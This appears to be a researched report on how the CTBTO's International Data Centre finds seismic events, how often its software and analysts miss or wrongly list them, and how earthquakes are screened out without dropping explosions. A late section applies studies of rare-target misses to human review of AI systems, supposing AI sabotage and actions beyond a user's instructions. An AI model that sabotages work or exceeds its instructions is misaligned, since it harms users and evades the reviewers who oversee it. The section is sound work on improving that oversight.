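Aftershocks can therefore delay the REB and hide a secret nuclear test, as the conference abstract *Efforts toward automatic aftershock sequences processing at the International Data Centre* points out. After another large earthquake off Sumatra, on 11 April 2012, the REB listed about 1,200 aftershocks in six weeks, including about 350 in the first 16 hours. Bobrov, Coyne and other CTBTO staff searched the same recordings for signals that resembled those of known aftershocks and found about 2,760 more candidates (*International Data Centre*, 2012). Analysts could check only about a tenth of these because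 they were all busy with routine work. In an earlier test of the method, described in *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011), an experienced lead analyst reviewed only 40 of 71 proposed events because the work takes so long.

The 2012 search still found five events from the first 24 hours that were missing from the REB, even though all seven stations used in the search had recorded them. The largest had a magnitude of 4.95, slightly above the 4.9 that the IDC measured for North Korea's nuclear test the following February. Bobrov and colleagues call such gaps unacceptable in test monitoring, even after an extremely large earthquake, and warn that a state could easily plan a hidden test around them. However, the state would need to have a device ready and wait for a great earthquake.

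## How often is the automatic event list wrong?

Analysts start from an automatic list called SEL3. It misses about three in ten of the events in the official Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB), and more than half of its entries are not in the REB. The International Data Centre (IDC) compares the lists using two measures. *Overlap* is the share of REB events that are also on the automatic list. *Inconsistency* is the share of entries on the automatic list that are not in the REB. From July 2018 to July 2019, SEL3's overlap averaged 69.75 percent and its inconsistency averaged 55.90 percent. If the REB were a perfect record, overlap would equal recall, and inconsistency would equal 100 percent minus precision. But analysts miss some events too, so both measure how well the two lists agree.

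### Errors in the detections

The network produces far more detections than events, and up to 90 percent of the detections may be false. In the week of March 2009 that Arora and colleagues studied, it produced roughly 120,000 detections, and the analysts' list had 832 events. Procopio, Young and Lewis, in *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness*, found that SEL3 had used only 9 percent of the about 45 million detections in the IDC's data from 1999 to 2009. The rest were not all false, since an unused detection may be a real wave from an event that too few stations recorded.

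Procopio and colleagues say this excess is intentional, because missing an important signal is far worse than recording a false one. The error rate is therefore high partly because of the thresholds the IDC has chosen. A false detection does little harm unless the association program uses it in an event.

### Counting missed and unmatched events

The IDC compared SEL3 with the REB for three months from 11 June 2012, and Arora and colleagues published the counts. An automatic event and an REB event counted as the same if they shared at least two detections that help to fix the event's time and location. They also had to be within 18 degrees, or about 2,000 kilometres, and two minutes of each other. If each match pairs one entry with one REB event, the results are:

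| | In the REB | Not in the REB | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On SEL3 | 5,921 | 6,537 | 12,458 |
| Not on SEL3 | 1,977 | Unknown | — |
| Total | 7,898 | — | — |

Overlap = 5,921 / 7,898 = 75.0 percent

Inconsistency = 6,537 / 12,458 = 52.5 percent

Overall accuracy has no meaning for the automatic event list. Calculating it would require counting the events that the software rightly left out, and there is no natural way to count things that did not happen.

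Of the 1,977 missed events, 340 had fewer than two usable automatic detections, which gave the association program very little data. The other 1,637 had at least two, but two detections do not always earn the 3.55 points that an automatic event needs, so some of these misses also resulted from weak or undetected signals. Even so, better detection alone would probably not have found most of the missed events.

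The IDC made the same comparison for 27.5 hours after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. Overlap and inconsistency were both lower, at 69 percent and 38 percent. Many of the aftershocks were large enough for several primary stations to record, which probably helped more of the automatic events qualify for the REB.

### Why an unmatched entry may be real

An entry with no match in the REB may still be a real event, because analysts save many events in the Late Event Bulletin (LEB) that are too weakly recorded for the REB. Such an entry is correct but still counts towards inconsistency.

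The error rate depends on whether it counts every SEL3 event missing from the REB or only those that analysts reject as false. Procopio and colleagues found that 53 percent of the 421,244 SEL3 events in their data did not reach the REB, and they call all of these "false events". Tibi, Encarnacao and colleagues report in *The Iterative Processing Framework* that analysts reject about 43 percent of SEL3 events as false in a typical year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that about 10 percent of SEL3 events are real but fall short of the REB's standard.

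Even the 43 percent probably includes some real events. Two arrays are enough to put an event on SEL3, but if no third station recorded it, the analyst normally has to reject it even if it was real. Such entries are common. According to Procopio and colleagues, 85 percent of SEL3 events built from two stations and 79 percent of those built from three did not reach the REB. An unmatched entry can also be a duplicate, created when the software splits one earthquake into two events. The true share of spurious entries is therefore unknown, but it is probably below 43 percent.

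### Which events the software misses

Arora and colleagues found that SEL3, the automatic list, included 69.7 percent of the 832 events in LEB, the analyst-reviewed list, for a test week in March 2009. For the events in both lists, SEL3's locations were off by 99 kilometres on average. The software misses small events more often than large ones, and does much worse when all the stations that detected an event lie to one side of it.

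| LEB events | Number | Share found by SEL3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude 2 to 3 | 36 | 50.0% |
| Magnitude 3 to 4 | 558 | 66.5% |
| Magnitude above 4 | 164 | 86.6% |
| Largest gap up to 90° | 55 | 100.0% |
| Largest gap 90° to 180° | 260 | 93.5% |
| Largest gap 180° to 270° | 273 | 59.7% |
| Largest gap above 270° | 244 | 48.8% |

The "gap" is the widest angle, seen from the event, that contains no detecting station. If the gap is less than 90 degrees, stations surround the event. If it is more than 270 degrees, all the detecting stations lie within a 90-degree arc, and their arrival times fix the location well in one direction but poorly in the other. The software may then build the event in the wrong place or not at all. Smaller events tend to have larger gaps because fewer stations detect them.

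SEL3 also included only 66 percent of events with a listed depth of zero, compared with 86 percent of those at depths of up to 100 kilometres. This difference could matter because nuclear tests take place near the surface, but much of it may be due to poor recordings rather than shallow depth. *Effects of stochastic and natural seismic noise* (Kitov, 2026) reports that the IDC sets the depth to zero when it cannot estimate it well. The zero-depth group therefore probably contains many poorly recorded events.

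The 22 misses above magnitude 4 in that one week matter more for the treaty, because an unmuffled one-kiloton explosion would also register above 4. Analysts necessarily added all 22, since the comparison includes only events on their list.

Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, trace one such miss, a magnitude 4.4 event off central Chile. Eight seismic stations detected it, with a largest azimuthal gap of 183 degrees. The event appeared in SEL1, the first automatic list, but not in SEL2 or SEL3, which use more data. The software had identified the wave type correctly at no more than one of the eight stations.

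The software often mislabels waves in that area. Analysts identified 1,913 waves at the station LPAZ as Pn, a type of P wave that travels along the top of the Earth's mantle. The software had used that label for only 130. If it labels a wave from a nearby source as one from far away, it uses the wrong travel time, and the detection may no longer fit the event.

The software has found all six North Korean nuclear tests. It found the first and smallest, of magnitude 4.1, from 13 waves. This record is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the software rarely misses explosions. If it missed 13 percent of them, which is about the share of ordinary events above magnitude 4 that it misses, it would still have a 42 percent chance of finding all six.

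### Why the published rates differ

Estimates of the share of reviewed events that SEL3 missed, or that analysts had to add, range from about 10 to 40 percent. Some of the lower ones are quite recent. Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, put the share of LEB events absent from SEL3 at about 20 percent. This is the conference abstract for the talk by Wang and colleagues, whose slides put it at 27 or 36 percent, depending on the method. The main estimates are:

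| Source | Period | Reviewed list | Basis of the count | Missed or added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procopio and colleagues | 1999–2009 | REB | Built by analysts | 13% |
| Tibi and colleagues | 2001 | LEB | Added by analysts | About 10% |
| Tibi and colleagues | 2017 | LEB | Added by analysts | About 30% |
| Arora and colleagues | One week, 2009 | LEB | Time and place | 30% |
| IDC evaluation | Three months, 2012 | REB | Two shared detections | 25% |
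| IDC statistics | July 2018–July 2019 | REB | Two shared detections | 30% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2010–2022 | LEB | Event identifier | 27% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2010–2022 | LEB | Bulletin comparison | 36% |
| Rambolamanana and colleagues | Not given | LEB | Event identifier | About 20% |
| Ali and Alamneh | Not given | LEB and REB | Added by scanning | 17–21% |
| Kitov | Not given | REB | Not started from SEL3 | About 40% |

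The two figures from the slides cover the same events, so the difference between them comes entirely from the matching method. Each event in the IDC's database keeps its identifier when an analyst changes its details, so an event whose identifier is not in SEL3 must be one the analysts added. By this method, Wang and colleagues counted 167,966 added events, or about 36 a day. When they then used a program that estimates which events in two bulletins are the same, the share of LEB events with no match in SEL3 rose to 36 percent.

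An event's identifier shows whether the analyst started from an automatic event, which is not quite the same as whether the software found the event. An automatic event keeps its identifier and counts as found even if the analyst moves it thousands of kilometres and replaces most of its detections. If the analyst instead deletes it and builds a better event from the same signals, the new event gets a new identifier and counts as missed.

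Methods that ignore identifiers also differ. Arora and colleagues required the two versions of an event to be within 5 degrees and 50 seconds of each other. They describe a small event north of New Zealand that analysts located with one station in New Zealand and two in Australia. The SEL3 solution used the two Australian stations and one in Argentina, which put the event more than 5 degrees away and 52 seconds late. By their rule, the software missed a real event and listed a spurious one. The IDC's rule of two shared detections would probably treat the same pair as a match. Kitov describes an even looser rule that requires only one shared P wave.

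The miss rate also depends on which reviewed list is used, because the software is more likely to miss the weak events that only the LEB includes. Wang and colleagues state that most of the added events are infrasound events, so their 27 percent figure probably overstates how often the software misses earthquakes and underground explosions.

The share of events that analysts add can rise even if the software gets no worse. Tibi and colleagues report that this share tripled between 2001 and 2017. During that period, the network grew and infrasound became part of routine analysis. Better search tools also raise the share, because every real event that analysts find with NET-VISA counts as another miss for the older program.

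None of this clearly explains why Kitov's figure is so high, because he gives neither a period nor a count. His own data give a lower figure for a very busy day, 30 July 2025, just after a great earthquake off Kamchatka in eastern Russia. The REB listed 801 events in the area that day. Of these, 603 started from SEL3, and analysts built the other 198, or 25 percent.

### Learning from the missed events

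IDC staff keep a separate database of events the software missed. Rambolamanana and colleagues explain that scripts compare SEL3 with the LEB and store the events whose identifiers appear only in the LEB. Staff then look for patterns in the size, location and detections of these events to find better settings for the automatic system, such as the rules for naming waves. The published accounts do not include figures for how many fewer events the software has missed as a result.

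Wang and colleagues also use past events to calculate how often each station detects an event of a given size in a given area. For the missed event off Chile, the three primary stations with the highest detection probabilities, all above 60 percent, were among those that SEL1 had used. The first automatic solution was therefore plausible, and the fault lay in the later processing. Other events may be missed because of the network. Ali and Alamneh suggest that missed events are often in regions with high background noise, and they use the same records to identify stations that may need a technical review.

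This database contains only misses that an analyst noticed, so retuning based on these records may do little to help the software detect the kinds of events that analysts also miss.

### Teaching software to recognise spurious events

The analysts' decisions also provide hundreds of thousands of examples for training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Researchers have used these examples to try to remove spurious events before an analyst sees them. Procopio and colleagues trained several classifiers on half of the SEL3 events in their data and tested them on the other half. The best used 18 measurements, including the number of stations, the strength of the signals and the uncertainty of the location. It was right 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for a simple rule that rejected every event located using four or fewer waves.

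The best classifier discarded 84 percent of the events that did not reach the REB, but also 18 percent of those that did. At that rate, it would discard almost 36,000 real events across the whole archive, more than the 30,606 that analysts had added because the software missed them. The researchers concluded that the results were not good enough to use.

Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, did better by making more use of missing detections. Of the 587,407 SEL1 events they used, about 42 percent had a match in the LEB. Their method estimates how likely each working station was to detect a proposed event, compares this with which stations did, and checks the arrival times and amplitudes. They trained their classifiers on data up to October 2022 and tested them on data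 from the following year.

Each classifier was set to keep 95 percent of the real events. A simple one that used size, depth and the number of stations rejected 30 percent of the false events. Adding arrival times and amplitudes raised this to 35 percent, and adding the pattern of detections and missing detections raised it to 59 percent. Arrival times help little because the association program has already chosen detections with times that fit. A more complex classifier, which also used the raw list of which stations had detected the event, rejected 72 percent.

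An earlier poster, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, in *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, gives results for several settings. For every 1,000 SEL1 events, about 416 of them real, they work out as follows:

| Real events lost | False events caught | Number of real events lost | Number of false events removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
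| 1% | 45% | 4 | 263 |
| 2.5% | 59% | 10 | 345 |
| 5% | 72% | 21 | 420 |
| 10% | 82% | 42 | 479 |

The best setting depends on how much worse it is to lose a real event than to keep a false one. When tuning NET-VISA, IDC staff treated a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one. By that standard, moving from 1 to 2.5 percent is worthwhile, because it removes about 13 more false events for each extra real one lost. Moving from 2.5 to 5 percent removes only about seven for each real one lost, so 2.5 percent is the best of these four settings. The IDC might reasonably give much more weight to losing an event that could be a nuclear test.

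These results are for SEL1, which has a larger share of false events than SEL3. Filtering such an early list is also riskier, because wrongly removing an event could stop the software from requesting the auxiliary data that would have confirmed it.

The classifier's mistakes can still be useful to analysts. Cohen and colleagues found that many of the real events it wrongly flagged had errors that analysts later corrected. In one case, two stations that should have detected an event seemed to have missed it. The analysts found its signals at both, and the corrected event scored much higher. A low score could prompt an analyst to check an event for missing signals before rejecting it.

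Cohen and colleagues deliberately left the event's location out of the measurements that the final classifier uses directly. Location would help predict which events are real, because most earthquakes happen in known zones. But if the classifier were more likely to reject events outside those zones, a state would have an obvious place to hide a test.

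## How often do the analysts make mistakes?

Analysts at the International Data Centre (IDC) seem to miss roughly one in ten of the events that meet their own standard for saving, though they miss few large ones. Their error rate is harder to measure than the software's because researchers usually treat the analysts' list of events as correct. If the software finds a real event that an analyst overlooked, researchers using that list count it as the software's mistake. The analysts' errors show up only when someone re-examines the same recordings or compares the list with outside evidence.

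### Going back over finished days

While testing NET-VISA, the newer association program, the IDC had two analysts re-examine three days of data that their colleagues had already reviewed. NET-VISA proposed 116 events that were not in the Late Event Bulletin (LEB), and the two analysts accepted 42. Six of the 42 had enough evidence for the official Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB).

If the three days matched the 2013 averages of 117 LEB events and 92 REB events a day, the original analysts missed about 11 percent of the known events that qualified for the LEB and 2 percent of those that qualified for the REB. The true shares could be higher, because the two analysts considered only events that NET-VISA proposed. The shares could also be lower, because the only evidence that the 42 events were real was the judgment of these same two analysts, who knew that software had suggested them.

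A longer re-examination gave a similar result. *Refinement and Testing of the Probabilistic Event Detection, Association, and Location Algorithm*, by Draelos, Ballard and colleagues, describes how an expert reviewed the data for 1 to 14 May 2010 again to produce a reliable list for testing PEDAL, an experimental association program from Sandia National Laboratories. The LEB had 1,356 events for those two weeks, and the expert found 185 more that met the same criteria, so the IDC's analysts had missed 12 percent of the 1,541 events. Including events that fell short of the criteria raised the expert's total to 1,846.

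Scoring the same PEDAL output against the longer list of 1,846 events, instead of the LEB, reduced its false events from 887 to 586. About a third of its apparent errors had therefore been real events missing from the analysts' list. The number of events PEDAL had missed rose from 168 to 332.

Young, Linville and colleagues suspected in *Global and Local Scale High-Resolution Seismic Event Catalogs for Algorithm Development* that the LEB was incomplete because the IDC's analysts had too little time. For the following two weeks, Sandia's expert worked without a deadline and dropped the minimum criteria altogether. The expert had more than 30 years' experience and spent over 60 hours on each day of data, according to *The Unconstrained Event Bulletin (UEB) for the IMS Seismic Network* (2017). The expert could record an event from two kinds of wave at a single station, and in rare cases from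 one P wave.

| Dates in May 2010 | Events in the LEB | Events after re-analysis | Standard for adding events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–14 | 1,356 | 1,541 | Same as the LEB |
| 1–14 | 1,356 | 1,846 | Looser than the LEB |
| 15–28 | 1,494 or 2,101 | About 11,400 | One station enough |

The two accounts of the last re-analysis give different starting totals, but in both the list grew more than fivefold. The IDC's analysts normally need three seismic stations to save an event, so leaving out most of the added events was not a mistake. By the re-analysis's very inclusive standard, the LEB is missing 9,802 events, more than the automatic list SEL3 is missing, probably because analysts reject real events that too few stations recorded.

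None of these re-analyses is a good test of whether analysts save false events, because each started from the LEB. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the IDC, because the expert spent sixty extra hours on a list that the team had already reviewed. That is nearly as long as the whole team took for its first pass through a day of data in 2014.

### Evidence from other networks

The International Seismological Centre (ISC), which combines reports from seismic networks around the world, publishes a set of events that seismologists have located to within 5 kilometres. These come from evidence independent of the IDC's lists. A comparison for 2013 checked which of them appeared in SEL3, the LEB and a trial run of NET-VISA:

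| Where the confirmed event appeared | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All three lists | 93 |
| NET-VISA only | 93 |
| NET-VISA and the LEB | 20 |
| The LEB only | 8 |

The analysts found 121 of these 214 events (57 percent), and NET-VISA found 206 (96 percent). The table leaves out events that only SEL3 found or that SEL3 shared with just one other list, so 57 percent is not the analysts' overall recall.

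The gap is much larger than the re-analyses would suggest, and several things may explain it. Such precise locations usually depend on dense local networks, which also record many events too small for three of the IDC's stations to detect. NET-VISA could list some of these events, but an analyst would have had to reject them. It also listed 62,487 events that year, compared with 42,782 in the LEB, which gave it more chances to match a confirmed event. But NET-VISA used the IDC's own data, so the analysts could probably have found at least some of the 93 events that only NET-VISA found.

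Arora and colleagues made a similar comparison with regional networks for their test week in March 2009. Most of the regional events were too small for the global network, so the low shares below are mainly a limit of the stations:

| Region | Events in the regional list | Found in the LEB | Found by NET-VISA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 1,565 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Continental United States | 132 | 3.0% | 14.4% |
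| Italy | 96 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Kazakhstan and nearby | 65 | 16.9% | 29.2% |

The difference between the last two columns is more informative about the analysts. In the United States, the LEB had 4 of the 132 events and NET-VISA had 19. So the analysts missed at least 15 confirmed events that were detectable in the IDC's data. Of the 13 events with a local magnitude between 3 and 4.5, NET-VISA found seven and the analysts found one.

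Some matches could be coincidences, since two events counted as the same if they were within 5 degrees and 50 seconds of each other. A randomly chosen moment would fall within 50 seconds of a listed event only about 2 percent of the time in the United States, but more than 20 percent of the time in Japan, where the regional network recorded an event every six or seven minutes. The American result is therefore more convincing.

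Arora and colleagues describe in detail one of the missed events, a magnitude 3.2 event in central Asia that the Kazakh network also recorded. NET-VISA built it from waves at three of the IDC's stations, which is enough for the LEB. Only one of the three was a primary station, so the event did not qualify for the REB as it stood. An analyst who had seen it might have found signals at other primary stations and added them.

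*The unique contribution of the IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin to global seismicity* (Koch and Kebede, 2010) describes quality checks of the REB against two other global bulletins for 2000 to 2008. It reports that the IDC missed few events of significant magnitude, and that it missed most of those because too few stations had recorded them. The paper's summary does not define "significant", so it is hard to say how far the finding applies to a small nuclear test. The analysts can also do worse when they are busiest. After the 2012 Sumatra earthquake, the REB lacked an aftershock of magnitude 4.95.

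### Listed events that may not be real

Analysts can also save events that never happened. The ISC discards events it considers fictitious. Koch (2015) found in *Quality Assessment of the Reviewed Event Bulletin* that the ISC discarded significantly more of the IDC's events in 2008–2012 than before, but Koch's summary does not give the number.

A disagreement with the ISC does not prove that the IDC was wrong. The IDC alone reported about a quarter of the events in the comparison for those years, and Koch and Kebede note that many such events are in remote or oceanic areas. If nobody else has stations nearby, there may be no independent record of a real event.

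NET-VISA can also help find doubtful events by comparing the probability that an event caused a set of detections with the probability that they have other explanations. A negative score means the other explanations are more likely. Kitov and Saragiotis, in *Spot check of seismic and infrasound data and products at the IDC*, report that 12 of the 84 REB events for 26 April 2020 (14 percent) had negative scores. They suggest that analysts may have put the wrong waves together or located the events poorly. Some of the 12 may therefore be real events with errors in them, and NET-VISA itself may be wrong about others. The 14 percent is best read as the share of one day's events worth a second look.

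When both bulletins list an event, they usually agree on where it was. In October 2020, they shared 2,315 events, and 95.3 percent of the paired locations were less than 1 degree (about 110 kilometres) apart. Eight pairs were at least 5 degrees apart, including two with an IDC magnitude of 4 or more. *An Eye on Reviewed Event Bulletin Quality* (Koch, 2023) found much the same agreement for all of 2020 as for 2012.

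The analysts' list may understate the uncertainty of some locations. In October 2020, the two bulletins' location ellipses overlapped for 75.5 percent of the shared events. If each ellipse contained the true location 90 percent of the time, both would contain it, and so overlap, in at least 80 percent of cases. So at least one of the bulletins seems somewhat overconfident. This may have more to do with the model of wave speeds than with the analysts.

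### The pull of the automatic list

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a first answer to influence later ones. Bondár, Arora and Le Bras (2019), in *NET-VISA: Evaluation of event location performance*, say the analyst-reviewed bulletin (LEB) is biased towards the automatic event list (SEL3) because analysts start from SEL3. They think many of the automatic events missing from the LEB could be real.

Part of this bias would exist even if every analyst had perfect judgment. Analysts look at every event on SEL3, but they consider an event missing from SEL3 only if another tool proposes it or someone notices an unused signal. The 42 events from the three-day test fit this explanation. The original analysts had not saved them, but two of their colleagues accepted them once software showed them.

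There is less evidence that analysts simply accept what the software proposes. They reject about 43 percent of SEL3 events and change the times of nearly half the arrivals in the events that reach the REB. Bondár and colleagues found that SEL3 tends to place events too deep, while depths in the LEB resemble those in a bulletin from the US National Earthquake Information Center. Analysts had evidently corrected much of the error.

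The bias also affects research. A program that finds the same events as SEL3 will score well against the LEB, while one that finds different real events will seem to produce false ones. Bondár and colleagues therefore used the American bulletin as their standard, although it includes some of the IDC's data and so is not fully independent either.

Analysts would probably produce a different reviewed list if they started from a different automated list. In and around the eastern Mediterranean, NET-VISA proposed 3,188 events between July 2018 and September 2019 and SEL3 proposed 1,478, so analysts starting from NET-VISA's list would have had more than twice as many to examine. Bondár and colleagues expect an LEB built from NET-VISA's events, with a better model of wave speeds, to look quite different.

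NET-VISA also learns from the analysts, because each week it updates much of its model of seismic signals from the latest 60 days of the LEB. If analysts consistently overlook a certain kind of event, the program gets few examples of it and may be less likely to propose such events. The existing scanning tools and comparisons with other networks could reduce this problem, but only for events they happen to reveal.

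### Checks on the analysts' work

The last stage of the IDC's quality control is a *spot check*. An independent reviewer looks for large events that are missing or false and for suspicious locations, according to *Web Based SCT* (Dricker, 2023). *Assessing the consistency, quality, and completeness of the Reviewed Event Bulleting* (Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov, 2017) describes the work as a longer analysis of selected data by experienced analysts without tight time limits, and warns that it takes a lot of staff.

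Some of these checks use software that compares new recordings with those of past events. Bobrov and colleagues used such comparisons to estimate that the REB lacks 50 to 70 percent of the events that the network could detect. The re-analyses found far fewer missing events under the LEB's criteria, and analysts still need to confirm the events proposed by the software.

In September 2024, the CTBTO tested the reviewed bulletin more formally by comparing three randomly selected REBs, which the IDC had made during the experiment, with a baseline list produced by an experienced team. Two programs matched the events and counted those that were missing or extra. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues explain in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* that the CTBTO had set the measures and requirements in advance. This tested the analysts more directly than a comparison with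 another network, because it did not penalise them for events that their stations could not record. However, human analysts also produced the baseline, so both teams could have missed the same event.

Experts can disagree about what counts as an event even when they have good data. During a trial of the international system in 1995, the REB lacked 207 events that the Norwegian institute NORSAR had listed between January and August. Mykkeltveit (1995) reports that NORSAR's analysts, who had long experience with their own seismic array, believed all 207 were real. But they had located the events using only that array, with errors of up to several hundred kilometres. Both groups may have been right by their own standards, since the REB required evidence from more stations.

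### Experiments on reviewers in other fields

Controlled experiments in medicine show that a machine's answer can strongly influence an expert. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, either by accepting wrong suggestions or by overlooking what the machine has not flagged. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

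Help from a good system can still reduce misses overall. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI system marked suspicious areas and sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that doctors found cancers between screening rounds in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. These cancers are a useful outside check because they include some that both the radiologists and the AI system missed. Radiologists also had about 44 percent fewer scans to read with AI support.

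The two results are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the advice is wrong, while the Swedish trial measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice in ordinary use. A team can therefore find more cancers with AI support and still be especially likely to miss the ones that the AI system misses. The equivalent danger for the IDC is that analysts miss an explosion that SEL3 omits.

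People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. When targets are rare, people seem to be more inclined to answer "no" and to stop looking sooner.

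### Why it may help to ask for every event

Nuclear tests are far rarer than cancers in a screening clinic. Of the 1.27 million events on SEL3 between June 1999 and May 2023, six were North Korean tests, or about one in 210,000. If the IDC had 10 to 20 analysts throughout, each would have been the first to review a test once every 40 to 80 years on average, so someone whose only task was to pick out nuclear tests could go a whole career without seeing one.

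The IDC's analysts have a different task, which is to list every real event. They accept more than half of the events SEL3 proposes, so they regularly find what they are looking for. They can list an explosion without recognising it as one, because they time its P waves and locate it in the same way as an earthquake. Judging the cause comes later. Ordinary earthquakes therefore give the analysts practice in the skills they would need for a nuclear test.

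The possible lesson for AI oversight is inferred from this arrangement and the experiments on rare targets. Reviewers who only have to say whether an AI system has committed sabotage will almost always answer "no". They might stay more alert if they instead recorded every action that went beyond the user's instructions, including harmless ones, and left judgments of intent or severity to a later step. For this to work, such actions would have to be fairly common, and reviewers would need some way to find out when they had missed one.

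People asked to list everything they find may still miss some rare targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for many kinds of forbidden items in luggage. Players were very poor at finding the rarest kinds, even though they had plenty of practice finding others. A small nuclear test should produce signals that an analyst would list anyway, but a new form of AI misconduct might not resemble the ordinary cases reviewers had practised on.

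The approach is also expensive, because analysts spend nearly all their time on events that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. An AI company could save labour by having software handle the ordinary cases and sending reviewers only the most alarming ones. But reviewers would then lose the routine work that keeps them in practice, and if most of the alarms were false, real problems would again be rare among the cases they saw.

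## How are ordinary earthquakes set aside without discarding an explosion?

The International Data Centre (IDC) sets an event aside only when a physical test gives strong evidence that it was not an explosion. It keeps everything else, including events too small or too poorly recorded to test. This removes only about a third of the events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) and leaves the rest for states to consider.

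Software screens events automatically as soon as the REB comes out. It first produces the Standard Event Bulletin (SEB), which lists every REB event with a category. It then removes the events in the category "screened out" to produce the Standard Screened Event Bulletin (SSEB), or screened bulletin.

Each screening test assumes that the event has the characteristics of an explosion and checks whether the measurements make that hard to believe. Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*, justify this by how serious each possible error would be. Screening out a real nuclear explosion could have grave political or even military consequences, whereas keeping an earthquake only makes the list of events longer.

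### Depth, surface waves and underwater sound

The depth test screens out an event if there is 97.5 percent confidence that its source was more than 10 kilometres down, which is too deep for a bomb. *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009) reports that the IDC also allows a fixed margin, for example 20 kilometres, for errors in its model of the Earth.

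Suppose the software estimates a depth of 40 kilometres with a standard error of 10. The lower confidence limit is 40 − 1.96 × 10, or about 20 kilometres, which would be deep enough to screen the event out. Subtracting the extra 20-kilometre margin brings the limit to almost zero, so the event stays on the list. With the same standard error, an event would need an estimated depth of about 50 kilometres to be screened out. The caution is reasonable because depth is hard to measure from distant stations, where a deeper source that went off slightly later produces nearly the same arrival times. In the early 2000s, the test removed about 15 percent of REB events.

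The second test, Ms:mb, compares two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures P waves that shake the ground about once a second. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface and take about 20 seconds per cycle. An explosion pushes outwards from a small space in a fraction of a second, which produces strong P waves. In an earthquake, the fault usually slips over a larger area and a longer time, so more of the energy goes into the slower waves. An explosion therefore tends to have a lower Ms than an earthquake with the same mb.

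Coyne and colleagues called this the most effective test in use at the IDC. It does not work for deep earthquakes, which, like explosions, produce weak surface waves, but the depth test can remove many of those earthquakes.

The third test is for events at sea. Sound travels very far through the ocean, so an underwater explosion would send a clear signal to the network's hydroacoustic stations. The software can screen out an event if it happened offshore in deep enough water, no land blocked the sound's path, and no explosion-like signal arrived.

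### How close the North Korean tests came to the line

The IDC originally separated explosions from earthquakes with the line

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2.

The software screened out an event if its Ms was above this line by more than a tolerance for measurement error. The designers had few IDC measurements of explosions, so they converted American magnitudes for past tests to the IDC's scale. They based the conversion on earthquakes, for which the IDC's mb averaged 0.4 units lower than the American one and its Ms 0.1 lower. Bowers and Selby report that later studies found almost no difference in mb for explosions. If the designers simply shifted the line by the earthquake differences, they put it about half a unit too high, which accidentally made the software less likely to screen out an explosion.

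Even so, the North Korean test of May 2009 fell on the earthquake side of the line. The IDC measured an mb of 4.51 and an Ms of 3.56. At that mb, the line is at an Ms of 1.25 × 4.51 − 2.2 = 3.44, so the explosion was 0.12 above it. It stayed in the screened bulletin only because this difference was within the tolerance. The IDC gives uncertainties of 0.04 for mb and 0.09 for Ms. If these are standard errors and the confidence level was 97.5 percent, the tolerance was about 0.20.

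More data would have made the test look more like an earthquake. In *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, Koch found usable surface waves at seven more of the network's stations, most of which gave higher readings than the original 15. The new average was 3.74, which is 0.30 above the screening line. Koch (2010) concluded in *Analysis of Reviewed Event Bulletin reported surface wave magnitudes* that, with these stations included, the test would most likely have been screened out under the rules of the time.

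The high readings came mainly from stations to the west and north-west. Koch could not tell whether the bias came from the explosion itself or from the rock the waves had crossed. Either way, adding stations in that direction made the average more precise but did not remove the bias.

### A more cautious line

The 2006 and 2009 tests led to a review of the IDC's screening. Neil Selby and colleagues recommended a line with a slope of 1, so that the test depends only on the difference Ms − mb. Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, presented a version of this test to a working group of member states. They took −1.4 as the average difference for explosions and calculated

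Z = (Ms − mb + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/n),

where n is the number of stations that measured Ms. A high Z means that the surface waves are too strong for a typical explosion. The term 0.1/n is noise at individual stations, which averaging reduces. The 0.15 is *model error*, which covers things like unusual rock around the source. It affects every station's reading of an event, so averaging cannot remove it.

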